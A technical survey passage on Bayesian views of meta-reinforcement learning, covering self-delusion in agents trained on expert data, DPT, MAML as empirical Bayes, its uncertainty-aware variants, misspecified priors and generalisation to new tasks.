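Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the chosen box contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats this choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that its box contains the prize, when the true probability is one half. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion.

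The error is one extra factor in the belief update. After an action a and an observation o, the two versions are

- for an action chosen by the expert, b′(M) ∝ b(M) × p(a | M) × p(o | M, a);
- for an action chosen by the agent, b′(M) ∝ b(M) × p(o | M, a).

The agent chose its action without knowing M, so the factor for that choice cancels, as in the earlier derivation of the belief, and only the outcome is evidence about M. In causal inference terms, the action is an intervention, which means it affects what happens next but carries no information about M.

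The extra factor can outweigh the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a noisy expert pulls the best of five arms 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. When a pull brings no reward, the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. An agent that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, so each unrewarded pull doubles them. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, two such agents settled on a wrong arm, and one of them pulled it 19 times and got five rewards. All three agents that treated their actions as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

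DPT avoids the problem through its second condition. The interactions can come from random play or a learning algorithm, since neither relies on knowing the task. The expert's knowledge enters only through the labels. When Lee and colleagues violated the condition by mixing expert choices into the interactions, the trained model behaved much like a cautious rule that avoids poorly tested arms. That is sensible if the test data also come from experts, because an arm that experts choose often is probably good. The same inference would mislead an agent if the choices in the data were its own.

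In 2021, Ortega and colleagues wrote that recordings of experts alone are generally not enough to train an adaptive agent, and described this as an open problem. They added that this limitation can be negligible when observations quickly reveal the task.

DPT's third condition makes use of the same effect. Without this condition, the model averages over the belief again at each step, which is like drawing a new guess at every step in the corridor. For the proof, Lee and colleagues therefore train the model to treat the actions in the current episode as the expert's. After going left, the model gives more weight to tasks where an expert would go left, so it keeps to one guess until the episode ends. The actions then join the ordinary history, where they no longer count as evidence. The experiments left out this condition, so the equivalence is only approximate for multi-step tasks.

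### Testing whether DPT samples from a posterior

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a transformer trained this way as implicitly building a posterior, sampling a task from it and following that task's best policy. But the theorem covers only the resulting actions, and it assumes a perfect fit.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested models trained in practice against two requirements that any posterior sampler must meet, whatever its prior. First, histories with the same sufficient statistic must lead to the same action probabilities, so shuffling past pulls should not change those probabilities. The network can keep the order in memory as long as its output does not depend on it.

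Second, the agent's current action probabilities must equal the average of the values it expects them to take later. In the two-pull example, the chance of choosing A starts at 0.45. After one pull of A, it becomes 0.6975 or 0.2025 with equal probability, which averages to 0.45. Testing this requires a model that can simulate future rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants of DPT that predict rewards as well as actions.

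On Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits, DPT and both variants violated the first requirement, and the variants also violated the second. This happened even when the models' regret closely tracked that of Thompson sampling. Forcing the models to ignore order did not remove the violations. A statistical test can detect deviations too small to affect the return, so these results don't show that DPT plays bandits badly, but they do show that a model can match Thompson sampling's regret without doing posterior sampling.

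Another option is to program the four steps explicitly. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) does this with language models, and *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports that such an agent keeps the original algorithm's efficient exploration. This builds sampling into the agent, but how well it works still depends on how well the language model updates the belief and plans for the sampled task.

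## MAML: a gradient step as inference from a learned prior

After meta-training, the agents described so far keep their weights fixed and adapt through a memory or an inferred variable. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed MAML, which instead adapts the weights by taking one or a few ordinary gradient steps on data from the new task. Meta-training chooses the weights from which those steps start, and Finn and colleagues described this as a search for weights that are easy to fine-tune. The Bayesian account, in which the starting weights describe a prior and the gradient steps approximate inference, came a year later.

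### The inner and outer loops

Let θ be the starting weights, which all tasks share, and φ the weights after adaptation to one task. In supervised learning, the inner loop takes a few labelled examples from a task and moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, with step size a:

φ = θ − a × ∇L_train(θ).

The outer loop measures the loss of φ on fresh examples from the same task and changes θ to reduce this loss across many tasks. Since φ depends on θ, the chain rule gives

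∇θ L_test(φ) = (I − a × ∇²L_train(θ)) × ∇L_test(φ),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇² stands for the second derivatives. These are expensive to compute, and leaving them out often costs little. On an image test with one labelled example for each of five classes, accuracy was 48.07% without them and 48.70% with them.

Finn and colleagues also trained a network on sine waves of varying amplitude and phase, and it could then adapt to a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the adapted network continued the wave in the other half, which a conventionally pretrained network could not do. The starting weights supplied information about the wave that the five points did not, as a prior would.

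In reinforcement learning, the loss is minus the expected return, and the agent has to collect its own data:

1. Run several episodes with the policy θ.
2. Take a policy-gradient step on their rewards to get φ.
3. Run new episodes with φ.
4. Change θ to increase the return of these new episodes.

Each further inner step needs new episodes, because a policy gradient requires data from the current policy. In the 2017 experiments, a point had to move to an unknown goal on a plane, and simulated robots had to run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed. MAML adapted much better after one update than a policy pretrained on all the tasks, and further updates helped. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, still uses the same inner step.

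Most of the locomotion tasks used 20 episodes of 200 steps for each update. The policy had no memory, so what the agent saw during those 4,000 steps could not change how it acted until the update, whereas VariBAD updates its belief after every step.

### Meta-training as empirical Bayes

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, start from a model with two levels. The shared parameters θ determine a prior p(φ | θ) over task parameters. Each task has its own φ from this prior, and φ in turn determines how probable the task's data are. The probability of all the data is then

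p(data | θ) = Π ∫ p(data of task j | φ) × p(φ | θ) dφ, multiplied over all tasks j.

Choosing the θ that maximizes this probability is called empirical Bayes, because it estimates the prior from data on many related tasks. For a neural network, the integral is intractable, so Grant and colleagues replace it with the likelihood at a single value of φ for each task, found by taking a few gradient steps from θ. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the result is MAML's objective. The outer loop estimates the prior, and the inner loop estimates the task parameters given that prior.

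The inner loop's result resembles a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable parameter value under the posterior. A MAP estimate balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior mean. Gradient descent that stops early strikes a similar balance, because it improves the fit but leaves the parameters close to their starting point θ.

For linear regression with squared error, Grant and colleagues use a proof from 1996 to show that any number of sufficiently small gradient steps from θ gives exactly the MAP estimate under some Gaussian prior with mean θ. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate is also the posterior mean, so MAML makes the same point predictions as full Bayesian inference under that prior. However, it gives no measure of uncertainty, because it uses a single parameter estimate instead of integrating over the posterior.

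MAML also scores φ on examples that the inner loop has not used. Zou and Lu (2020), in *Gradient-EM Bayesian Meta-learning*, point out that this corresponds to a slightly different quantity,

log p(test data | training data, θ) = log p(all data | θ) − log p(training data | θ).

If the model is right, maximising either the held-out objective or the full log p(all data | θ) recovers the correct prior given enough tasks. The held-out objective gives a noisier estimate but discourages the inner loop from overfitting.

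### Early stopping in one dimension

The linear case leaves open which Gaussian prior the gradient steps imply. One dimension is enough to find out. Suppose that the loss is ½h(φ − φ*)², where φ* fits the data best and h is the curvature, which says how sharply the data favour φ*. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to φ* by 1 − ah. After k steps from θ,

φₖ = c × θ + (1 − c) × φ*, with c = (1 − ah)ᵏ.

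Now take a Gaussian prior with mean θ and precision q, where precision is the inverse of the variance. The MAP estimate puts weight q/(q + h) on θ. Setting this equal to c gives

q = h × c / (1 − c).

This is the one-dimensional case of the covariance formula in Grant and colleagues' paper. The answer depends on h, so the implied prior changes with the data.

For example, suppose the task is to estimate a number from noisy observations with variance 1, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The curvature then equals the number of observations. The table uses a step size of 0.1 and five steps, with θ = 0 and observations that average 1. Its last column shows the Bayesian estimate under a fixed prior.

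| Observations | Weight left on θ | Precision of the implied prior | Estimate after five steps | Estimate with a fixed prior of precision 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

With four observations, the result of gradient descent barely depends on its starting point, while the fixed prior still accounts for about a quarter of the estimate. A real prior would not weaken because more data arrived. With more than ten observations, the five steps overshoot, and no Gaussian prior reproduces the result.

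The error is in the opposite direction if the loss averages over observations instead of summing over them. The curvature then stays at 1, and five steps cover 41% of the distance whether there is one observation or a thousand. Bayesian inference would give this result only if the precision of the prior grew in proportion to the amount of data.

For a single step, which Finn and colleagues used to train their policies, the formula reduces to q = 1/a − h. Adding the curvature h gives the precision of the implied posterior, which is therefore 1/a for every data set.

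The other half of the claim, that the initialisation is the prior mean, is more accurate. If every task has the same number of observations, the θ that minimises the average test error in this example is exactly the mean of the task parameters. Meta-training does not learn the width of the prior unless it also adjusts the step size, which Finn and colleagues mention as an option. Even then, no single step size gives the correct weight on θ for every amount of data. If the task parameters have variance 1, a step size of 0.129 gives the correct weight of 0.5 after one observation. After four observations the weight should be 0.2, but the same step size gives 0.03.

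In a linear model with many parameters, the formula applies separately to each direction in which the curvature is constant. The curvature depends only on the inputs, not on the answers. MAML with a fixed step size therefore uses the same prior for every task if all tasks have the same inputs; otherwise the prior varies from task to task.

### Neural networks

Grant and colleagues say that in a nonlinear network, early stopping need not produce the most probable value under any posterior specified in advance. They describe the result as the mode of an "implicit posterior". In *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) call the equivalence "only locally approximate" and the exact form of the prior intractable. They add that this implicit prior can work better in practice than a simple Gaussian, because it reflects the structure of the network.

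That may be so, but it weakens the Bayesian claim, because one can make almost any value the mode of a posterior by choosing the prior afterwards. The Bayesian description is informative only if the same prior explains the results on many different data sets, and in the one-dimensional example it does not when the amount of data varies.

A network also has many sets of weights φ, some far apart, that solve the same task about equally well, so a prior over weights isn't a prior over tasks. Zou and Lu suggest that MAML works by finding a small region that contains at least one good solution for most tasks. To test this on sine waves and handwritten characters, they took the adapted weights for many tasks and started new adaptations from random points between them. These points also worked well. They had lower error than the trained initialisation before adaptation but adapted less well in a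 few steps. Meta-training selects the initialisation for how well gradient steps work from there, so it is more than an average solution.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens the link

The derivation needs a likelihood, p(data | φ). In regression, φ defines a model of how the task produces its answers, so the data are evidence about φ. In MAML's reinforcement learning version, φ defines a policy, which determines what the agent does, while the rewards and transitions come from the environment. Expected return measures how good a policy is, not how probable the observations were.

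Policy-gradient steps and Bayesian updates respond differently to reward scale and the amount of data. If a designer doubles every reward and the agent knows this, its belief about the task should not change, but a plain policy-gradient step becomes twice as long. Collecting 2,000 episodes instead of 20 should make the belief much sharper, but the expected policy-gradient step stays the same because the gradient is averaged over episodes. The extra episodes only reduce the noise in the step.

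Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm problem shows how a gradient step can differ from Bayesian inference. A reward of 0.3 from the informative arm means that arm 3 is the best. Suppose the policy has one adjustable preference for each arm, and the ten ordinary arms are equally likely to be chosen at first. A policy-gradient step on that pull changes the preference for the informative arm and shifts the other ten by equal amounts. The policy is then no more likely to choose arm 3 than arm 4, although a Bayesian agent would be certain that arm 3 is the best. A larger network might learn weights that make the size of the step encode which arm is best, but this would be a learned code rather than a MAP estimate.

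Adaptation also produces a single φ, without the uncertainty that VariBAD's belief represents. An agent that keeps only an estimate cannot distinguish an untried arm from one with nine wins and nine losses, although in the two-pull example only the untried arm is worth testing.

Finally, the agent collects its own data, so the policy θ must already explore to gather experience that makes the update useful. The objective counts only the return after the update and excludes rewards earned during this exploration, so even a perfect solution would not be Bayes-optimal for the whole trial.

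### Treating return as a likelihood

Defenders of the Bayesian reading can answer the first objection by defining a likelihood from the return. Let J(φ) be the return of policy φ and let

q(φ) ∝ p(φ) × exp( J(φ) / η ),

where the temperature η sets how strongly return counts. This is the distribution that maximises expected return minus η times the divergence from the prior p. Gradient steps on J from θ can then pass for an approximate search for its mode. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, use a version with an entropy bonus in place of the prior, and Zou and Lu treat the negative loss as a log-likelihood.

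The mathematics is sound, but q is a posterior over policies. It ranks them by their return, which is different from inferring which task the agent is in. Suppose a task is fully known and two policies have returns of 1.0 and 0.9. With equal prior weights and η = 0.1, q gives them 73% and 27%, even though nothing is uncertain. Conversely, if two tasks have the same best policy, q can concentrate on that policy while the agent has no information about which task it faces.

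Zou and Lu note that with unlimited data their posterior concentrates on the optimal policy. This requires the exponent to sum returns as data accumulate, because with an average return and a fixed temperature, q stays spread out however much data there is. Neither summing nor averaging reproduces the correct rate of learning. We can compare always pulling arm A with always pulling arm B, whose known payout is 0.55, using η = 0.25.

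| Results from arm A | q for A, average return | q for A, summed return | True probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 1 loss | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 9 wins, 9 losses | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Posterior sampling would use the last column, which follows from the prior and the data. The middle columns depend on the temperature η, which the designer chooses.

*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes a more recent variation that does contain an ordinary likelihood. It approximates the policy near the initialisation by a linear model of its log-probabilities and turns the one-step update into weighted logistic regression, so estimating the outcome of an update takes little compute. But the examples in this regression are the agent's actions in particular states, so the likelihood is still about which action to take rather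 than which task produced the data.

### Putting uncertainty back

Several methods replace MAML's point estimate with a distribution. Grant and colleagues' version, LLAMA, uses a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian around the adapted weights and sets its width from the curvature at that point. This adds ½ log det H to the loss for each task, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. Accuracy on the five-class image test rose from 48.70% to 49.40%, a gain well below the margins of error of about 1.8 points. In practice, LLAMA departs from its derivation by using a fixed prior precision of 0.001 instead of the one implied by early stopping, and by giving log det H a weight of one millionth instead of one half.

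Probabilistic MAML (PLATIPUS) learns a distribution over starting weights. At test time it draws a starting point, takes gradient steps and repeats this to get several candidate solutions. The main test used photographs of faces where three different rules fitted the training examples. MAML found only one rule each time, while PLATIPUS found 1.94 on average, with 87.8% accuracy against MAML's 89.0%. MAML with noise added to its gradient found 1.89 rules, but its accuracy fell to 84.3%, so PLATIPUS's variational training mainly helped to keep the varied solutions accurate.

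The spread of these solutions isn't quite that of a posterior, even in one dimension. Gradient steps multiply the distance between any two starting points by c, so they multiply the variance by c². Bayes' rule multiplies the variance of the implied prior by c. If the starting points are drawn from that prior, then after one observation in the earlier example the solutions keep 35% of the variance when they should keep 59%. Training can learn a wider starting distribution to make up for this, but not one that is right for every amount of data. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the variance is "relatively impoverished" and may do badly when some tasks are more ambiguous than others.

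Bayesian MAML, by Kim and colleagues, keeps several copies of the network, called particles. Each particle follows a weighted average of all the particles' gradients, with nearby particles counting more, and a repulsion term stops them from collapsing onto one solution. With a single particle, this is ordinary MAML. Kim and colleagues also replace the outer loss with a "chaser" loss, which compares the particles after adaptation with the same particles after extra steps on more data. Minimizing it moves the starting points to bring the first set closer to the second.

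Zou and Lu's gradient-EM method changes how the outer loop learns the prior. It computes one approximate posterior from the training data and another from all the data, then shifts the prior mean in the direction from the first posterior's mean to the second's. The outer loop uses only the results of adaptation, so it doesn't have to differentiate through the inner steps, which takes a lot of computation, and the inner loop can use any optimiser.

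Only two of the four had reinforcement learning tests in these papers.

| Method | Source of the spread | RL test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA | Gaussian around the adapted weights | None | – |
| PLATIPUS | Random starting weights | None | – |
| Bayesian MAML | Interacting copies of the policy | Navigation; simulated ant and cheetah | Clearly better than an ensemble of separate MAML policies when the unknown was a direction, slightly better when it was a speed |
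| Gradient-EM | Gaussian over weights | Navigation and simulated locomotion | Better than MAML with the held-out objective; less good without it |

These results, from 2018 and 2020, measure return. Neither paper checked whether the spread of policies matched the agent's uncertainty about the task. Zou and Lu did measure calibration on image classification, but image classification has a real likelihood. The average gap between confidence and accuracy there was 0.010 for their method and 0.047 for MAML.

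Kim and colleagues credit their gains on the direction tasks to better exploration, since an agent can always look for a faster way to run. That kind of exploration improves a policy for a known direction, but it doesn't help the agent find out which of the two directions the task rewards. The first few rewards would normally reveal that. Using more particles also didn't always help. The benchmarks were easy, too. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, say that the cheetah task can be learned in a few gradient steps from random weights, and advise researchers to stop using it.

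### Credit for useful exploration

Stadie and colleagues worked on the exploration problem directly. The return after adaptation depends on θ in two ways. The starting weights affect where a given set of episodes leads, and they also affect which episodes the agent collects. If τ stands for the episodes before the update and R for the return after it, the full gradient is the average of

R × ∇θ log π_φ(actions after the update) + R × ∇θ log π_θ(actions in τ).

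The original MAML implementation used only the first term. In the treasure hunt, this term can improve what the agent learns from climbing the mountain, but it gives no direct credit to the decision to climb. The second term makes climbing more likely if the agent earned more reward in the episodes after the update. Stadie and colleagues added the second term and named the result E-MAML.

Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML on Krazy World, a grid whose tiles may give rewards, kill the agent, block its way or teleport it. The colours and effects change between tasks, so the agent has to find out what each tile does. E-MAML learned faster than MAML and visited more types of tile, but MAML eventually reached a similar score. RL² and the variant that excludes early episodes from the return did better than both on a set of mazes, probably because remembering the layout matters more there. They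 call it an open question whether the added term works by encouraging exploration.

E-MAML's second term is also crude because it gives every action before the update the same credit, including actions that had nothing to do with the later success. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ProMP*, trace credit through the update. An early action gets credit to the extent that it moves the weights in a direction that raises later return. The existing DiCE estimator could compute this, but *MAME* (2019) explains that its gradients vary a great deal from sample to sample. ProMP's estimator is slightly biased but has much lower variance.

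Its full objective, as given in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), combines PPO's clipped loss for the adapted policy with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new starting policies. The penalty is meant to keep each meta-training step small. Although it looks like the prior term in an ELBO, it has no role when the agent adapts to a new task.

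Rothfuss and colleagues reported that ProMP behaved better before adaptation than earlier meta-RL methods and improved on their sample efficiency, computing time and final performance. Within a year, PEARL outperformed ProMP by reusing old data. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) treats MAML, E-MAML and DiCE as sharing the same inner step but differing in how they estimate second derivatives, and adds a second-order correction to ProMP.

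Another option is to separate the two jobs. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that meta-learns a policy for exploring and trains a second policy from scratch in each task, with a fixed schedule that favours the exploring policy at first. Because the schedule does not depend on what the agent has found, the agent may keep exploring after the task is clear or stop before it is. More accurate credit assignment can teach the starting policy to collect informative episodes, but a MAML agent without memory still cannot adjust its search between updates in response to what it finds. Such an agent can keep learning by gradient steps when a task is unlike those in training, though this advantage depends on the task distribution.

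## What each method assumes about the distribution of tasks

All of these methods learn their prior from sampled tasks, so they rely heavily on the sample resembling later tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz follow the usual convention that tasks may differ in their rewards, transitions and starting states but share an observation space and horizon. The methods differ in what else they need and in which kinds of uncertainty they can represent.

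| Method | What training needs | Must the task stay fixed during a trial? | Form of the belief | Where the prior sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Sampled tasks with rewards | No, if tasks also change during training | None prescribed; a memory state takes its place | Network weights |
| VariBAD | Sampled tasks with rewards; the decoder learns from the same trials | Yes, one value of the latent variable has to explain the whole trial | Gaussian with independent components | A standard Gaussian, and the weights that give it meaning |
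| PEARL | Sampled tasks with rewards; recent data for the encoder | Yes, the belief ignores the order of events | Product of Gaussians, one per transition | A standard Gaussian, and the weights that give it meaning |
| MAML | Sampled tasks with rewards; new episodes after every update | Yes, the update is useful only if the task is still the same | A single set of weights, without any spread | Starting weights and step size |
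| Beliefs trained on task labels | Sampled tasks, each with a description | Yes, if each trial has one label | Any distribution that the output layer can express | Weights of the belief network |

A recurrent network trained on tasks that change can learn to discount old evidence, but PEARL cannot. PEARL multiplies one factor per transition regardless of order, so an observation from before a change counts as much as one from after it.

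A Gaussian belief has a single peak, so it represents two separate possibilities poorly. In the corridor with a goal five steps away at one end or the other, suppose the latent variable records the goal's position. The Gaussian with the correct mean and variance is then centred on the middle of the corridor, and 38% of draws from it fall within 2.5 steps of the middle, where the goal never is. PEARL acts on a draw, so it could act as if the goal were there. VariBAD's policy can learn that a wide Gaussian around the middle means the goal is at one end or the other. Either method can also avoid the problem if training produces a latent variable that arranges the tasks differently.

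*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* represents rewards and transitions as linear functions of learned features, with a prior over the coefficients and the noise level, so that the posterior stays exact. It assumes that some set of coefficients on these features fits each new task; otherwise the update gives the wrong answer. The method also treats rewards and transitions as independent in the prior, so what the agent learns about one does not change its belief about the other.

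### A fair coin under the wrong prior

Suppose that every coin in training lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, and that the agent then meets a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. With a surplus of two heads, the odds are 16 to 1 and the predicted probability of heads is

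(16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 13/17, or about 0.76.

With a fair coin, the typical size of the surplus grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, there is a 92% chance that heads and tails differ by at least two. A lead of ten is not unusual, and it makes the odds a million to one. More data therefore make the agent more certain of a false hypothesis. The prediction returns to 0.5 whenever heads and tails are level, but in the long run it is nearly always close to 0.2 or 0.8. Its log loss is then about 0.32 bits per toss higher than that of the correct prediction. The Laplace predictor, whose prior covers every bias, would usually be within 0.1 of the right answer after 100 tosses.

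The earlier bound on the extra loss from not knowing the task, log(1/p(M)), is infinite here because the prior probability of a fair coin is zero. If the prior gave the fair coin even one chance in a thousand, the total extra loss would be at most about ten bits, however long the sequence. With that prior and equal numbers of heads and tails, the fair coin would become more likely than the other two coins together after 32 tosses.

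These figures describe an exact Bayesian predictor. A trained network may not match it after an even split in 100 tosses, because either training coin would produce such a split only about once in 60 billion sequences.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

The idea that a small prior probability is enough is known as the "grain of truth" condition. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that it says little about short trials, which may end before the evidence outweighs the prior. They asked how much Thompson sampling loses over H pulls of a bandit if it starts from the wrong prior. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the arms' average payouts never differ by more than B, the loss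 compared with Thompson sampling under the true prior is at most

2 × H² × ε × B.

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the wrong prior can change the agent's choice of arm. At any step, the two posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average, so the choice changes with probability at most 2ε. Over the whole trial, the probability of any change is at most 2Hε. The other factor of H comes from the number of pulls on which the agent can lose reward, because once the histories differ, it may lose up to B on every pull.

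No agent can lose more than H × B in total, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2H), which is 0.005 for a trial of 100 pulls. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that the loss can grow with the square of H. They constructed priors, with many more arms than pulls, for which the loss is about H²ε/2 when average payouts lie between 0 and 1.

A Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive to the difference between f and g. The bound from *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, 2 × C × T × ‖f − g‖₁, grows only linearly with the number of steps T. Drawing tasks from f instead of g changes the average cost of any fixed policy by at most C × T × ‖f − g‖₁. The bound has a factor of 2 because the policy that is best under g may do worse under f by up to this amount, and the policy that is best under f may do better under f than under g by up to the same amount.

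With 100 steps, payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.001, the Bayes-optimal agent for the wrong prior loses at most 0.4. For Thompson sampling, the upper bound is 20, and the actual loss on the hardest priors is roughly 5. Each loss is relative to the same kind of agent with the correct prior, so the comparison is not exact. The linear bound holds only if the agent is exactly optimal for its assumed prior. The bound by Simchowitz and colleagues is n times as large for algorithms that choose an arm from n posterior samples as for those that use one sample.

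For independent arms whose payout probabilities follow Beta distributions, the number of earlier tasks an agent needs to estimate the prior to within an error of ε grows as 1/ε². If trials become twice as long, ε must be four times smaller to keep the same guarantee on total loss, which takes 16 times as many tasks.

In one simulation, six arms formed two groups of three with strongly correlated payouts, and each trial had ten pulls. An agent that learned only the arms' average payouts levelled off at much lower performance than one that also learned the correlations. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the second agent performed almost as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior. A prior can therefore be badly wrong even if it is right about each arm separately.

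### When the prior is a list of training tasks

A simulator can often generate a new task for each training trial. With real robots or recorded data, the number of tasks is usually fixed, so the agent's prior covers only those tasks, like the ten goals on the half-circle. A powerful network can learn to recognise which training task it is in and carry out a memorised solution. The training objective rewards this, so better optimisation does not prevent it.

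*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) constructs a family of tasks that requires an enormous list of training tasks. Each task has its own string of T binary digits, which the transitions reveal one at a time with some noise. Only the last action has a cost, and the right choice depends on the string. There are 2ᵀ such tasks, and even 2ᵀ random draws, about a million when T is 20, miss about 37% of them because some tasks are drawn more than once. When an agent that is optimal for the sample meets a missing task, it treats the digits as a noisy reading of a task on its list and may choose the wrong last action.

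The example does not contradict the bound that grows only linearly with trial length, because the estimate of the prior improves more slowly when tasks have more parameters, and here every digit is a parameter.

Regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective, can discourage memorisation. Tamar and colleagues penalise concentrated action probabilities, so the penalty is smallest when all actions are equally likely. Without this penalty, removing one training task can abruptly switch the best policy from one action to another. With a penalty of weight λ, the effect of removing one of N tasks shrinks as 1/(λN), and a policy that hardly depends on any single task cannot have memorised them all. However, the penalty also pushes the policy towards random behaviour.

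The guarantee also needs strong assumptions. Either every history possible in one task must be possible in all of them, or the set of tasks must be finite, with none too rare. Tamar and colleagues call their results somewhat pessimistic, because agents often get several attempts. In the digit example, the cost at the end of the first episode shows which action is right. An agent that uses this information makes the mistake only once, even if its prior was useless.

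*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* uses density estimation to change the prior instead of the policy. Its version of VariBAD uses the encoder's output at the end of each training trial as a description of the task. It samples new descriptions close to these, and the decoder generates the rewards and transitions of the invented tasks. The policy trains on both real and invented tasks.

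A simpler method, which creates new tasks by averaging the descriptions of real ones, did worse at finding a goal on the half-circle. This is probably because the average of two goals on an arc lies inside the half-circle, where no goal ever is. Any way of filling the gaps between training tasks makes an assumption about the prior, and averaging made a wrong one in this case.

### Uncertainty left over from training

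A limited training set creates uncertainty even when the task is fully observable. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed an agent a picture of an item of clothing and let it guess the category until it was right, losing one point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the answer, so the best policy on the training images is to name the right category immediately. On new images, a standard agent sometimes guessed wrong and then repeated the same guess at every step.

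Suppose that, given its training data, an agent should assign a probability of 90% to "shirt" and 10% to "coat", and that it has 20 guesses and loses a point for each wrong one. Always guessing "shirt" loses 2 points on average, while guessing "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.1. The best agent without memory guesses "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of the time, and loses about 0.6. If the agent were certain of the answers on the training images, all three strategies would do equally well there, so training does not favour the better ones.

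Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting decision problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observed MDP). The agent cannot observe which of the environments consistent with the training data is the real one. A BAMDP also treats the environment's identity as hidden, but in an epistemic POMDP the belief comes from the training set before the test episode begins. If the prior over environments is right, the policy that solves this problem has the highest expected return on new tasks.

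That policy may take actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments. In another example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works in 95% of zoos. Once the robot has practiced enough on the training zoos, following the map is the better choice in all of them. But in a new zoo, a robot that reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly would do better to look through the windows.

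Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random resamples of the training tasks and penalises each one for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. LEEP was tested on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. After training on 200 levels, it scored higher on new levels than the standard algorithm PPO in three of four games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained network, and LEEP avoided this. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude approximation of a posterior. The theory behind LEEP also covers only policies without memory, so LEEP does not teach an agent to rule out guesses that have already failed.

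### Tasks from outside the training distribution

So far, the new tasks have come from the training distribution. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested agents on tasks that had zero probability in training. For example, an agent trained on goals in the left quarter of a circle had to find goals in another quarter. In theory, an agent that keeps taking gradient steps can eventually learn any task, but one that adapts only through a fixed network has no such guarantee.

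The table gives their scores for adapting to a single new task. A score of 1 means the agent performed as well as one trained on the new task from scratch, and 0 means it performed no better than an untrained network. The cheetah and the ant are simulated robots.

| Agent | Navigation | Navigation with rare rewards | Cheetah, new speeds | Cheetah, from speeds to directions | Between cheetah and ant |
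|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², memory only | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², with gradient steps | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, belief only | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, with gradient steps | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD hardly adapted, and in the navigation task they did worse than an untrained network. One would expect this from an agent whose prior excludes the true task. Gradient steps help because they change the weights, and with them the prior, so they can assign probability to tasks that the old prior ruled out. This change is not a Bayesian update from the original prior.

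The comparison provides little evidence about speed, since the fixed-weight agents adapted within a few episodes while the others had a much larger budget. Gradient steps also don't guarantee adaptation. MAML scored zero because it explored only in the direction where the training goals had been and found no reward to learn from. The navigation results also depended on how far the tasks had moved. Goals in a neighbouring quarter of the circle were generally easier to adapt to than goals on the opposite side.

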